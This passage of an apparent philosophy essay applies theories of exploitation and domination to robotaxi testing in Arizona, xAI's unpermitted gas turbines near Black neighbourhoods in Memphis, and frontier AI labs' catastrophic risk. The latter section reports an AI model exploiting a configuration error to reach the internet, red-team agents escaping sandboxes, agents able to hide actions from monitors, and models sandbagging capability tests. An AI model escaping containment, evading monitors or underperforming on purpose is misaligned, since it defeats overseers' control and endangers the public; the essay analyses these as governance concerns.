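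This is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that a dominating imposition of risk is likely to be impermissible "independently of any other moral considerations, such as any benefits". They also adapt a rule from Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if and only if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. They add that exposure is acceptable if and only if it involves no domination. If that is right, and driving involves some domination, driving is unacceptable however useful it is. They could drop this condition and keep weighing benefits, but then they would need a rule for how much benefit is enough, and they give none.

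There is now also evidence that driverless cars have benefits. If Waymo's comparison is right, its cars had about 96 fewer crashes with injuries over 68.6 million miles in the Phoenix area than average human drivers would have had (1.40 fewer per million miles). Some of the people who escaped injury probably live in Chandler. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that the benefits for O'Polka don't "seem" to outweigh the domination, but they don't say whether preventing 96 crashes, or many more, would change their minds.

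They might do better to explain the difference in terms of control. A driver needs a licence, has to follow rules that she and the pedestrians both help to choose, and can go to prison for driving recklessly. She doesn't endanger people at will or with impunity, so there is little domination for the benefits of driving to outweigh. The early Arizona tests were subject to fewer checks, so they involved more domination that needed justifying. On this explanation, playing frisbee and commuting would still be acceptable, and the charge against Waymo would be weaker in 2026 than in 2018, at least in California. But we still wouldn't know how large a benefit justifies the domination that remains.

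### Domination without gain

Suppose a charity had tested driverless ambulances in Chandler on the same terms as Waymo, lost money on every trip and then closed. The O'Polkas would have had the same complaint, because nobody would have asked them and they couldn't have stopped the tests. The Domination Account can explain this, since its definition doesn't mention any benefit to the party imposing the risk. But the charity would have gained nothing from the O'Polkas, so it would have dominated them without exploiting them.

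Waymo and Uber hoped to make money, but that isn't enough to show exploitation either, since they hoped to make it from passengers and the O'Polkas weren't passengers. The relevant gain would be whatever the companies saved because the residents had no veto. Uber's move to Arizona is some evidence of such a saving, because the company left its home state when regulators there insisted on a permit. But a state permit wouldn't have required the residents' consent, and nobody knows what the O'Polkas would have asked for.

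## A Memphis neighbourhood beside an AI data centre, and structural injustice

The O'Polkas could blame one company for the vans on their street, but people in southern Memphis, Tennessee, who breathe exhaust from the gas turbines that power an AI data centre could blame several groups. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the turbines. Officials in neighbouring Mississippi let it run them without permits, the regional power supplier couldn't deliver enough electricity in time, and earlier generations of planners and businesses put much of the city's industry near Black neighbourhoods. Most of the people in these groups probably thought they were acting within the rules.

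Two books by Iris Marion Young bear on cases like this. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she described exploitation as a steady transfer of energies from one social group to another. *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, is about who has to act when an injustice comes from many people's ordinary choices.

### Two data centres and 69 turbines

In 2024, xAI set up its Colossus data centre in a disused Electrolux factory in south-west Memphis, a few miles from Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that freed slaves founded in the 1860s. The grid couldn't supply all the power xAI wanted, so the company brought in gas turbines. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, xAI ran as many as 35, which the civil rights organisation NAACP said lacked permits. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for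 the other 15.

xAI chose Whitehaven, also in southern Memphis, for its second and much larger data centre, Colossus 2, but put the turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote that turbines on flatbed trailers counted as mobile, so xAI could run them for up to a year without air permits. The company began with 18, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and by the end of July 2026 it had 69. Their combined capacity rivalled that of the state's largest power stations.

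The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. xAI argued that mobile turbines need no permit, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that the law's provision allowing private citizens to sue was unconstitutional. It also warned that a sudden loss of power would largely stop its chatbot, Grok, from working, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). In June, the Justice Department took xAI's side, partly on national security grounds.

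On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown refused the department's request to end the case, and on 30 October she refused xAI's. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) details the second ruling, in which she concluded that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She has not decided whether xAI is liable. Mississippi's regulator replied that her order doesn't bind it, according to Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*. By the end of November, the federal government was asking to appeal her refusal to dismiss the case, according to Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026).

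xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026, may not need the temporary turbines much longer. It has agreed with the state to remove them by July 2027 and is building a permanent gas plant at the same site. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional power supplier, has also connected Colossus 2 to the grid, as Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports. Musk says the connection will provide almost a gigawatt, a figure the TVA has not confirmed.

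### What people breathe

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog and fine particles. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellites to study the air around the Southaven plant and found that nitrogen dioxide near the turbines was about 50% higher from April to July 2026 than in the two previous years. No other place among the 656 American urban locations they examined had shown such an unusual increase since 2020.

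About 116,000 people live in the area where the pollution rose most, and two-thirds of them are in Tennessee. Of these residents, 76 per cent are Black and 27 per cent live below the federal poverty line. The poverty rate is 18 per cent in Memphis's county and 10 per cent in Southaven's. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor with recent data is 25 km away, so without the satellites there would be little direct evidence of the increase.

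Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year through fine particles. They leave out other effects, such as childhood asthma. The true figure may be much higher, because estimates of the plant's emissions differ by a factor of four. Qiang and colleagues used turbine models and running hours to estimate emissions of 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimated 870 kg an hour from satellite images calibrated against seven power plants with monitored emissions. That is about 19 times the rate expected from the state's permit for the permanent plant. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher figure would mean about 18 deaths a year.

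Both papers conclude that the turbines caused a large increase, though they are preprints and other scientists may still find mistakes in them. Neither measures the turbines at the first Colossus site, so they provide little evidence about the air in Boxtown.

xAI has one good point on its side that it doesn't seem to have made in court. Counting sulphur dioxide and soot as well as nitrogen oxides, Qiang and colleagues find that the turbines do about as much damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, which still burns coal. Waiting for the grid might therefore not have saved lives overall. It would have spared the people closest to the turbines, though, since the extra nitrogen dioxide is concentrated in their neighbourhoods.

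### Why the site was cheap to use

Jia, James and Kedia (2014), in *Relationship of Racial Composition and Cancer Risks from Air Toxics Exposure*, trace the clustering of industry in Memphis to racial segregation, unequal power and discriminatory planning and zoning. Using data from 2005, they found that cancer risk from toxic air pollution was 6 per cent higher in mostly Black areas than in mostly white ones. The risk from factories and other industrial sites alone was 38 per cent higher.

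But traffic accounted for 39 per cent of the total gap and industrial sites for only 10 per cent, because industrial emissions had fallen over many years. Existing sites do more to explain where the next industrial project goes. In 2020, a land agent for a planned oil pipeline told residents of south-west Memphis that its route followed "a point of least resistance". The residents campaigned against the pipeline, and the companies abandoned it in 2021.

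xAI could also use what earlier companies had left behind. The first Colossus occupies an empty factory that had received large public subsidies. The turbines in Southaven stand on a former Duke Energy site, 1.5 km from a TVA gas plant. A company in a hurry saves time on a site like this, because officials and neighbours are used to seeing industry there.

xAI was in a hurry. Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, cites an estimate that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt of power. At that rate, a site that draws about 1,000 megawatts would bring in at least $10 billion a year, so even a short wait for grid power would have been very expensive.

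The rules for temporary turbines then made it cheap to pollute. Catalysts (selective catalytic reduction) can remove most of the nitrogen oxides, and 14 of the 69 turbines had them. Qiang and colleagues calculate that catalysts on a new turbine prevent enough harm to cover their cost after nine or ten years, and that over 30 years the benefits are about one and a half times the cost. But Mississippi expects a mobile turbine to leave within 12 months, and the federal category for temporary turbines allows 24. An official who considers a single stay will conclude that catalysts aren't worth the cost, as will one who considers 30 years but counts only harm within Mississippi, since more than 80 per cent of the deaths occur in other states.

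The company that leases out the turbines can later move them to another town, where officials may make the same calculation. A turbine could run for decades without catalysts even though nobody made an obvious mistake.

Finally, cheap housing keeps people near the plant. Taylor Logsdon, whom Gaffney interviewed, bought her house in Southaven for $79,000 and pays about $500 a month on the mortgage. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she doesn't think they could afford to move. In July, CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* (2026) reported that the mayor had advised residents to "consider selling".

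### A steady transfer of energies

Young's account of exploitation starts from Marx's view that workers produce more than they receive and owners keep the difference. She thought something similar happened between other groups. Wives did housework and gave emotional care that freed their husbands for public life, and Black Americans did menial work that raised the standing of the people they served. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes her definition, which refers to social processes that cause "a transfer of energies from one group to another to produce unequal distributions".

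On this account, a husband who is kind and generous can still benefit from the exploitation of women, because the transfer depends on shared expectations about who does what for whom. Young also treated exploitation as one of five "faces" of oppression, along with marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence.

Branford and Kraft apply the account to AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. Researchers at universities and small laboratories work to improve scores on these tests. Well-funded companies increasingly create the most popular benchmarks and can turn the field's shared progress into products and prestige. Although anybody is free to publish a benchmark, Branford and Kraft argue that few people have the resources to make one influential or to profit from the results.

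The benchmark case suits Young's definition because the researchers put their energies into something that benefits someone else. It is harder to say that a woman who breathes exhaust in southern Memphis is putting her energies into Grok. She does no work for xAI, so her case raises the same difficulty for Young's definition as for Vrousalis's narrower one, which requires the exploiter to appropriate labour.

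Branford and Kraft interpret Young more broadly, describing exploitation as regularly converting the "burdens, risks, and productive energies" of some people into benefits for others. With burdens and risks included, the Memphis case might qualify, because xAI saved the cost of catalysts and the neighbours bore the pollution. But this seems to stretch the idea too far, because it would also cover a driver who skips a brake inspection. Exploitation would then mean little more than what economists call an externality, a burden that falls on someone outside the deal.

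Powerlessness describes the neighbours better. They have to live with other people's decisions about their air. Young gives a similar example in the 1990 book, in which people in a rural Massachusetts town organise against a hazardous waste plant. Their main complaint is that state law doesn't let them refuse it. Young uses the example to argue that theories of justice focus too much on how goods are distributed and too little on who makes the decisions.

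### A larger cheque

A fair-share theorist could, surprisingly, recommend that xAI keep polluting and pay its neighbours generously. Qiang and colleagues find that fitting catalysts to the turbines that lack them would prevent harm worth less than 8 per cent of the cost, because the turbines are due to leave soon. Even if emissions were four times higher, the harm prevented would be worth less than a third of the cost. Suppose the catalysts cost 100 and would prevent harm worth 8. If xAI leaves them off and pays the neighbours 54, xAI and the neighbours each end up 46 better off than if the catalysts were fitted, which is an equal split of the surplus.

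xAI could easily afford it. Qiang and colleagues value the deaths at $49 million a year, which is about half of one per cent of the $10 billion that a data centre of this size might bring in.

The money paid so far does not look like compensation. Southaven gave xAI a 51-acre police training site in exchange for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new city facilities (Strebig 2026, *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*). "They made an offer the city couldn't really refuse," said Charlie Hoots, an alderman who later voted against xAI's plans for a data centre on the site. The swap benefits a city in Mississippi, but most of the people in the polluted area live in Tennessee. A proposal by Memphis officials to spend a quarter of xAI's city property tax on neighbourhoods within five miles of the first Colossus would come closer to benefit-sharing.

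Young argued that redistributing goods can't end exploitation while the practices that cause it stay in place, because they will reproduce the inequality. Paying residents in Memphis would not change the exemption for trailers or the one-year calculation. SpaceX plans a Colossus 3 in Cochise County, Arizona, which would also run on gas turbines until the local utility can supply it, according to KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026). Planning commissioners there have scheduled a vote on the project, so residents have at least an indirect way to refuse it.

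This argument is stronger against a single payment than against a general rule. If every operator had to pay for the damage a turbine did wherever it was used, buyers would have a reason to fit catalysts from the start, because over 30 years the catalysts are worth more than they cost. A fair-share theorist can support that rule, and Young would presumably count it as a structural change. The two would still disagree about whether the neighbours should have a say as well as payment.

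Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone in the world is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, probably including AI, even if they did not directly contribute to making them. They distinguish this from a right to help govern the technology, which they think people probably also have. Giving everyone in southern Memphis a share of xAI's profits, whether the company paid it directly or the government did so through a national plan for sharing AI wealth, would partly meet their claim to material benefit without giving them any say in how the technology is governed.

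### Shared responsibility

Courts usually look for the person whose wrongful act caused a harm. Young called this the liability model and thought it worked badly for structural injustice, where thousands of people contribute a little by doing what everyone does. She proposed a social connection model, in which people share responsibility for an injustice if their actions help to sustain the process that produces it. This forward-looking responsibility requires them to join with others in changing the process, but doesn't imply that they are guilty.

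Not everyone has to do the same amount. Young suggested that people consider their power over the process, how much they gain from it, how strong their interest is in changing it, and whether they can act with others. In the Memphis case, Grok's users have a little responsibility and SpaceX's shareholders have more. Anthropic, which KJZZ reports is leasing the first Colossus to train its model Claude, didn't choose the site but gains from it. Young thought that victims share responsibility too, because they have the strongest interest in change. This view, though it sounds harsh, fits what the NAACP and the residents suing over noise have done.

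This could obscure xAI's responsibility. If everyone from the county's old zoning officials to a teenager chatting with Grok is responsible, the company that bought the gas seems to be only one contributor among many. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a related objection in her foreword to the 2011 book, arguing that if people are never to blame for past failures to act, they can put off acting forever.

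However, Young didn't intend the social connection model to replace liability, and people who break the law or knowingly harm others are still to blame. If Judge Brown finds that xAI broke the Clean Air Act, the company will be liable in the ordinary way, whatever anyone else did. Mississippi has separately accused xAI of starting construction in Southaven without water permits, and SpaceX has told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million. The company says it is cooperating with the regulator.

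The case is harder to judge if an appeal court decides that the turbines were legal all along, but the political theorist Maeve McKeown offers an answer. As Branford and Kraft explain, she distinguishes *pure* structural injustice, which comes from many people acting acceptably, from two kinds that involve powerful agents. An injustice is *avoidable* if someone has the power to end it and doesn't. For example, rich states could end homelessness, which Young had treated as structural without drawing this distinction. An injustice is *deliberate* if powerful agents keep it going for their own gain, as when multinational companies lobby to keep garment workers' wages low. In both cases, McKeown holds the powerful morally responsible for changing the situation.

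The pollution in southern Memphis is avoidable. Adding catalysts to the turbines that lack them would prevent about 88 per cent of the deaths, according to Qiang and colleagues. Running the cleanest turbines first would prevent 20 to 34 per cent of them and require no new equipment. It is less clear whether the injustice is also deliberate. xAI asked the court to strike down the law that lets citizens sue polluters, which would have weakened people's protection across the country. But defendants often try every available argument.

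McKeown's answer is limited here because xAI can clean up its own turbines, but only governments can change the rules that make it pointless to fit catalysts for a short stay. Qiang and colleagues recommend emission standards that follow a turbine from site to site. A proposed federal rule that might do this reached the White House for review in October 2026. So the federal government probably has the most power over the structure, and it has used its power in court to defend xAI.

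### Is xAI an exploiter?

Young's theories don't require anyone to be an exploiter in the ordinary sense. But xAI may be one under Vrousalis's broader definition, which doesn't require labour. In Arizona, it was hard to show that Waymo had gained anything from the residents' lack of a veto. In Southaven, the exemption removed the check that the ordinary permit process would have placed on xAI. When xAI went through that process for its permanent plant, the permit required catalysts and continuous monitoring. By running the temporary turbines without a permit, xAI avoided the cost of these and opened its data centre sooner.

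xAI can reply that it relied on a letter from the state, and that a company isn't taking advantage of anyone when it does what the regulator says it may do. This is a reasonable defence of its decision to begin. It is weaker for what happened after February 2026, when the NAACP gave notice that it would sue over the pollution. The complaint counted at least 27 turbines on the site in early April, and by the end of July there were 69, most of them without catalysts. Ferguson's fairness account requires an exploiter to know that its gains wrong someone or to be culpably unaware of it. After the notice, xAI could no longer say that nobody had told it.

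## The leading AI laboratories and the people they put at risk

Scientists could measure what xAI's turbines added to the air over southern Memphis. They can't measure in the same way the chance that a future AI system will escape human control or help somebody start a pandemic. If there is such a chance, the companies building the most powerful systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, expose everyone to it, including people who have never used their products. The case for calling this exploitation has four steps:

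1. A few laboratories decide how much catastrophic risk everyone bears.
2. The people exposed can't check those decisions or get away from the risk.
3. The laboratories gain from exposing them.
4. Gaining from uncontrolled power over vulnerable people is exploitation.

If all four claims are true, it follows that the laboratories exploit nearly everyone alive, but only if the laboratories gain *because* nobody can check them.

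### Who decides how much risk to take

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a canal just as the bridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was writing in August 2025, when Sam Altman was deciding whether to release GPT-5, and he points out that the taxi driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would put at risk. The absence of a catastrophe when GPT-5 came out that month is weak evidence that the risk was worth taking, since the taxi would also land safely 99 times in 100.

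If an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Häggström gives this figure a lot of weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns that a laboratory can't apply such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be about 49 per cent.

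Each laboratory decides how much risk it adds to a total that nobody sets, so it is slightly misleading to claim that the laboratories decide how much risk everyone bears.

The leading laboratories certainly decide how much they themselves contribute to the risk. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There are respectable reasons for the change, since a careful company that stops alone might only hand the lead to careless ones. But Anthropic made, interpreted and withdrew the promise itself, and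 the people the promise protected had no part in those decisions.

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sealed environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and announced this on 23 October.

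Pausing was the right thing to do, and OpenAI must have given something up to do it. But OpenAI chose how long to stop and judged for itself whether the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. The people OpenAI puts at risk depend on its continuing to behave well, as the slaves of Pettit's kind master depend on his.

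It would be odd for these companies to argue that they impose no catastrophic risk because the danger is imaginary. Häggström recalls that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023. Altman and Amodei may be wrong, but Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small, and he doubts that their tests can show this. No set of tests can cover every situation that a system will meet. A clever enough system could deliberately do badly on a test of its dangerous abilities. A company also has to run the system to test it, which may already be dangerous. OpenAI's September incident illustrates this last problem, because the model reached the internet from inside the company's own research systems.

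### What could stop a laboratory

Republican theorists will ask whether the people exposed, or someone answerable to them, could have stopped any of these decisions. Five outside checks were in place or on the way by the end of 2026.

| Check | What it does | Could it stop a decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission's enforcement powers, since August 2026 | Officials can demand information, fine developers and order a model off the European market | Yes, for sales in Europe |
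| New York's law, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models must publish safety plans and report incidents | No |
| Illinois's audits, from 2028 | Auditors examine developers | Not by themselves |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | No, because it is voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 | Outside experts work inside the company | No, though they can raise the alarm |

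Only the European Commission has the power to stop anything the laboratories do, and they badly want to sell in Europe. But an order to withdraw a model from the European market would do little about a model still being trained in California, and OpenAI's incident happened during training. The Commission's officials are also accountable only to Europeans.

Maas (2025), in her Delft doctoral thesis *Freedom in the Digital Age*, explains why most of the other checks fall short. She argues that the developers of AI systems for hospitals, banks and public offices dominate the people whom those systems affect, because these people depend on the developers' choices and can't hold anyone to account for them. In her view, the people affected must be able to force the developers to serve their interests, and control by a third party isn't enough. Openness isn't enough either, since a dictator can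 be open about how he intends to rule. People will learn more from New York's reports about what the laboratories are doing, but the laboratories will remain free to continue.

Maas is also sceptical of the European law. Under its rules on high-risk systems, companies have to involve outsiders only where "appropriate", and much of the detail is left to technical standards that industry employees help to write. These employees need a degree or industrial experience but no training in law or the humanities, even though their job includes turning human rights into engineering rules. These complaints are fair, but an official who can order a product off the market is a stronger check than a consultation, and the Commission gained that power over general-purpose models only after she had finished writing.

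Evaluators who work inside a laboratory may notice problems early, but the company controls their access and can ignore them. They would have much more influence if they could publish whatever they found.

Perhaps a company can restrain itself by taking its duties seriously. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) give this idea some support in a paper on the ethical risks of AI, using robotaxis and AI-designed surgical tools as examples. They distinguish three roles in any risk: deciding on it, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. A party that decides and benefits while others bear the danger has a reason to take more risk than it would if it bore the danger itself. The others then depend on that party, and Douglas and colleagues argue that its obligations to them can keep this dependence from becoming domination, but only if it fulfils those obligations.

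This wrongly makes domination depend on how the powerful party behaves, so a slaveholder who met all his obligations would not dominate anyone. Douglas and colleagues use a better account from the political theorist Frank Lovett, who holds that power is arbitrary unless effective rules that everyone knows about constrain it from outside. Anthropic's pledge to pause was a rule that everyone knew about, but it did not constrain Anthropic from outside because Anthropic could delete it.

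The three roles also overlap more for catastrophic risk than for robotaxis. A laboratory's executives would die in an extinction like everyone else, and many of the people exposed benefit a little from AI. A herder in northern Kenya and a laboratory's chief executive may face the same one-in-a-million chance of death, but only the executive stands to become very rich if things go well.

### Law, leaving and consent

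Developers can point out that the law already binds them, and the Australian inquiry into the Medicare incident showed that a government can at least make a company explain itself. But if a system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Companies sometimes take on a risk themselves, as Microsoft did when it promised to pay the legal costs of customers who infringe copyright by using its AI tools, but no company could make a similar promise about extinction.

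A better objection to the claim that nobody can check the laboratories is that legislatures could pass stricter laws whenever they liked, so the laboratories act with the public's permission. This objection is weakened by how quickly the laboratories act and how widely they operate. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, whereas OpenAI stopped and restarted its most advanced training within a fortnight. *Digital Domination* describes both problems for social media companies, which change their products faster than governments can write rules and operate in countries whose voters have no power over them. When a man used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, for example, OpenAI ended the campaign by blocking his access, which may have been sensible but meant that a company settled a question about an election.

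Many of the people AI developers put at risk live outside the jurisdictions that regulate those developers, and catastrophic risk makes this problem worse because it extends to people everywhere. Only about one person in ten lives in the United States or the European Union, so even excellent American and European laws would leave most of the people exposed without a say.

*Digital Domination* argues that being able to leave a platform doesn't free users from its power, for two reasons. Avoiding a company like Google would mean disconnecting almost entirely from the internet, even for work, and people who leave a platform still live under politicians whom its remaining users helped to elect. The second reason is stronger for catastrophic risk, because cancelling a subscription doesn't make anyone safer. Maas says that a borrower is less dominated by a bank's loan algorithm if she can try other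 banks. Additional AI laboratories don't help bystanders in this way, because each one is another source of danger.

Häggström rejects giving everyone a veto, which pedestrians and householders lacked in the earlier cases, because it would in effect ban every project that affects many people. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson says that anything weaker than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, since people can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. Data centres are already an election issue, but voters' opinions about their electricity bills don't amount to consent to a risk of extinction.

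If the proper check on the laboratories is a fair vote, they benefit from its absence only to the extent that voters would have restrained them. Some people would have refused the risk at any price, but that isn't enough to show that the laboratories exploited anyone, because those people could have lost a fair vote.

### What the laboratories gain from the exposure

Suppose a laboratory makes 300 by releasing a system now. If voters had controlled the decision, they would have insisted on precautions costing 30 and a delay costing another 50, leaving the laboratory with 220. It therefore gained 80 by exposing them to risk without their control, and would have made the other 220 anyway. If voters would have refused the release altogether, the whole 300 came from their lack of control. If they would have approved the release as it was, the laboratory gained nothing from their lack of control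 and owes them nothing on that ground.

Nobody knows the real figures, but some kinds of gain plainly belong in the 80. The clearest is the money a company saves by skipping precautions. OpenAI's current spending on reviewing past incidents gives some idea of how much it saved by monitoring its agents less closely before. During the September pause, OpenAI took less than two weeks to find and repair ways out of its sealed environments that had presumably been there for some time. It might have done this sooner, though agents good enough to find them may not have existed much earlier.

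Speed is harder to count, because it is valuable mainly when others are slower. Imagine two laboratories that can either take care or race, with these profits for whichever one we consider:

| | Its rival takes care | Its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It takes care | 10 | 4 |
| It races | 15 | 8 |

Each laboratory makes more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race. Each then makes 8 instead of the 10 it would have made if both had been careful. A laboratory that races against a careful rival does make 5 more than if both had been careful, but at the expense of the rival, which makes 6 less. If the real race is like this, it is dangerous and rather stupid, but the laboratories don't profit from exposing the public to risk.

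The real race doesn't seem to have made them poorer, though. An industry that had waited for the public's approval would probably have reached valuations like Anthropic's later, if at all. So some, but not all, of the gain from speed belongs in the 80.

Laboratories also learn from the public. When a company releases a system that it doesn't fully understand, millions of people explore it for free. Häggström notes that users keep discovering new abilities in the most advanced models for many months after release. This is the only gain that looks like the unpaid labour in Vrousalis's narrower definition, since a person who corrects a chatbot does a little work for its owner. Vrousalis also thinks that people who control knowledge and technical expertise can exploit those who don't, much as factory owners exploit workers. But users chose to use the chatbot and usually get something in return,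 while the bystanders, who have the better complaint about the risk, teach the company nothing.

Customers pay because the laboratories' systems write code and answer questions, and they would pay at least as much for a safe system that did the same. Most of the revenue therefore does not come from exposing people to risk.

### Power that nobody holds alone

In Vrousalis's example Three Thugs, three thugs threaten a man. Each is too weak to beat him up alone, but all three together could, and everyone knows this. One thug demands the man's money, gets it and runs off without sharing. Vrousalis says that each thug dominates the man, although each needs the others to be there. He uses the case to defend his claim about the power that employers hold as a group.

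The example helps explain why nobody restrains the laboratories, but it doesn't fit the danger itself. One laboratory might be able to cause a catastrophe without any help, so the laboratories look more like three strong muggers than three weak ones. A government could probably stop a laboratory that had no rivals, but it hesitates to stop one of several because the others would pull ahead. Häggström mentions the "but China" argument, which he thinks is all too common, as one reason people give for doubting that regulation can work. Each laboratory escapes control partly because its rivals are there, just as the thief got the money partly because the other two thugs were there, and like the thief, it can keep what it makes.

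In a footnote, Vrousalis sets conditions for one class to dominate another. Members of the dominating class must have common interests and some way to stop one another from breaking ranks. Capitalists have the state for this purpose. The laboratories compete fiercely, and none of them can stop another from slowing down or supporting strict laws, so they don't dominate the rest of us as a class in his sense. If they agreed among themselves to slow down, the world might well be safer. But the agreement would also give them a means to act as a group, which they now lack, and somebody outside the industry would need to supervise it.

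### Does competition leave them any choice?

Each laboratory can say that it would like to be more careful but that competition prevents it. This would be a good defence on Goodin's account, which requires the exploiter to have discretion, but not on Vrousalis's. He writes that "there is nothing contradictory in the thought that A is forced to exploit B". On his view, competition might excuse a laboratory, but the laboratory could still be exploiting people.

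Goodin's view seemed better for the factory owner who makes next to nothing and can't afford to offer better terms. The laboratories, unlike him, have something to give up. Another of Vrousalis's footnotes may help them more. There he counts using someone's vulnerability to get richer as exploitation, but not using it only to avoid becoming worse off. A struggling company that cut its safety tests to survive could use this defence, but it is less convincing from a company as rich as Anthropic.

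It is also doubtful that anyone forced the laboratories. Häggström gives four explanations for why they carry on: they think someone else will build the technology if they don't, they believe humanity needs them to get there first, they are overconfident about solving the safety problems, and they want the money. He adds that explaining behaviour doesn't excuse it, and compares the companies to players who always betray their partner in a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of situation in the table of profits above. He also recalls that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI later grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Each company joined the race voluntarily and made it harder for the others to slow down.

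Still, a company's belief that it is safer than its rivals could be sincere and even true. If a reckless company would take Anthropic's place, Anthropic lowers the total risk by staying in business, much as a robotaxi lowers the risk on a street if it replaces a worse human driver. It would then be hard to accuse Anthropic of recklessness. But if several laboratories each believe that they are the safest, at most one of them is right, and no one outside the laboratories has the authority to decide which one.

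### Recklessness or exploitation?

If Häggström's driver jumped the bridge, we would call him reckless. Few people would say that he exploited his passengers, although he would have saved five minutes by ignoring them and they couldn't get out. Perhaps this is because he didn't need them, since he could have saved the same five minutes in an empty taxi.

On John Roemer's theory, one group exploits another only if, roughly, the first would be worse off if the second left and took what it owns. Roemer needs something like this condition because otherwise two people who owned unequal amounts but had never met could count as exploiter and exploited. A factory owner clearly meets the condition, since he would be ruined if his workers left. The laboratories meet it for their customers and the people who label their data, but not for bystanders, because they would be no worse off if everyone who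 has no dealings with them left.

One can reject Roemer's condition, which would also clear xAI of exploiting its neighbours, because the turbines would run just as well beside empty houses. Vrousalis's general definition has no such condition and requires only that the exploiter extract a net benefit from a vulnerable person. Someone who shifts onto other people a burden that he should have borne has arguably extracted something from them. But this is a weaker form of exploitation than the workshop owner's, because the laboratories mostly make their money elsewhere, and bystanders' lack of power keeps them from getting in the way.

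Domination describes the bystanders' position better, but it is hard to say who is dominated and from what moment. Maas takes this difficulty from the debate about whom a mugger loose in a park dominates. A loan algorithm raises the same questions, since it has no obvious hold over a woman who hasn't applied for a loan. Maas answers that the root of the problem is an economic order that lets innovators release new products before any rules exist and leaves objectors to prove that the products are harmful. She concludes that everyone in a digital society is dominated by whichever innovators succeed next. That is too vague, because a company that doesn't exist yet has no power over anybody.

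Catastrophic risk makes her questions easier to answer. Domination begins when a laboratory can run a system that might cause a disaster and nobody answerable to the people exposed can stop it. Everyone is exposed at once, whether or not they apply for anything. To show who holds the power, Maas points to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development and gathered more than 30,000 signatures. It was addressed to the AI laboratories, presumably because only they could agree to a pause.

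The remedy depends on whether a laboratory is accused of recklessness, exploitation or domination. A reckless laboratory could fix the problem on its own by making its systems safe enough. A laboratory that gave away everything it gained by exposing people to risk would no longer be exploiting anyone, but it would still dominate people by deciding for them how much danger they should live with.

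## The offers of 2026 to share AI wealth with the public

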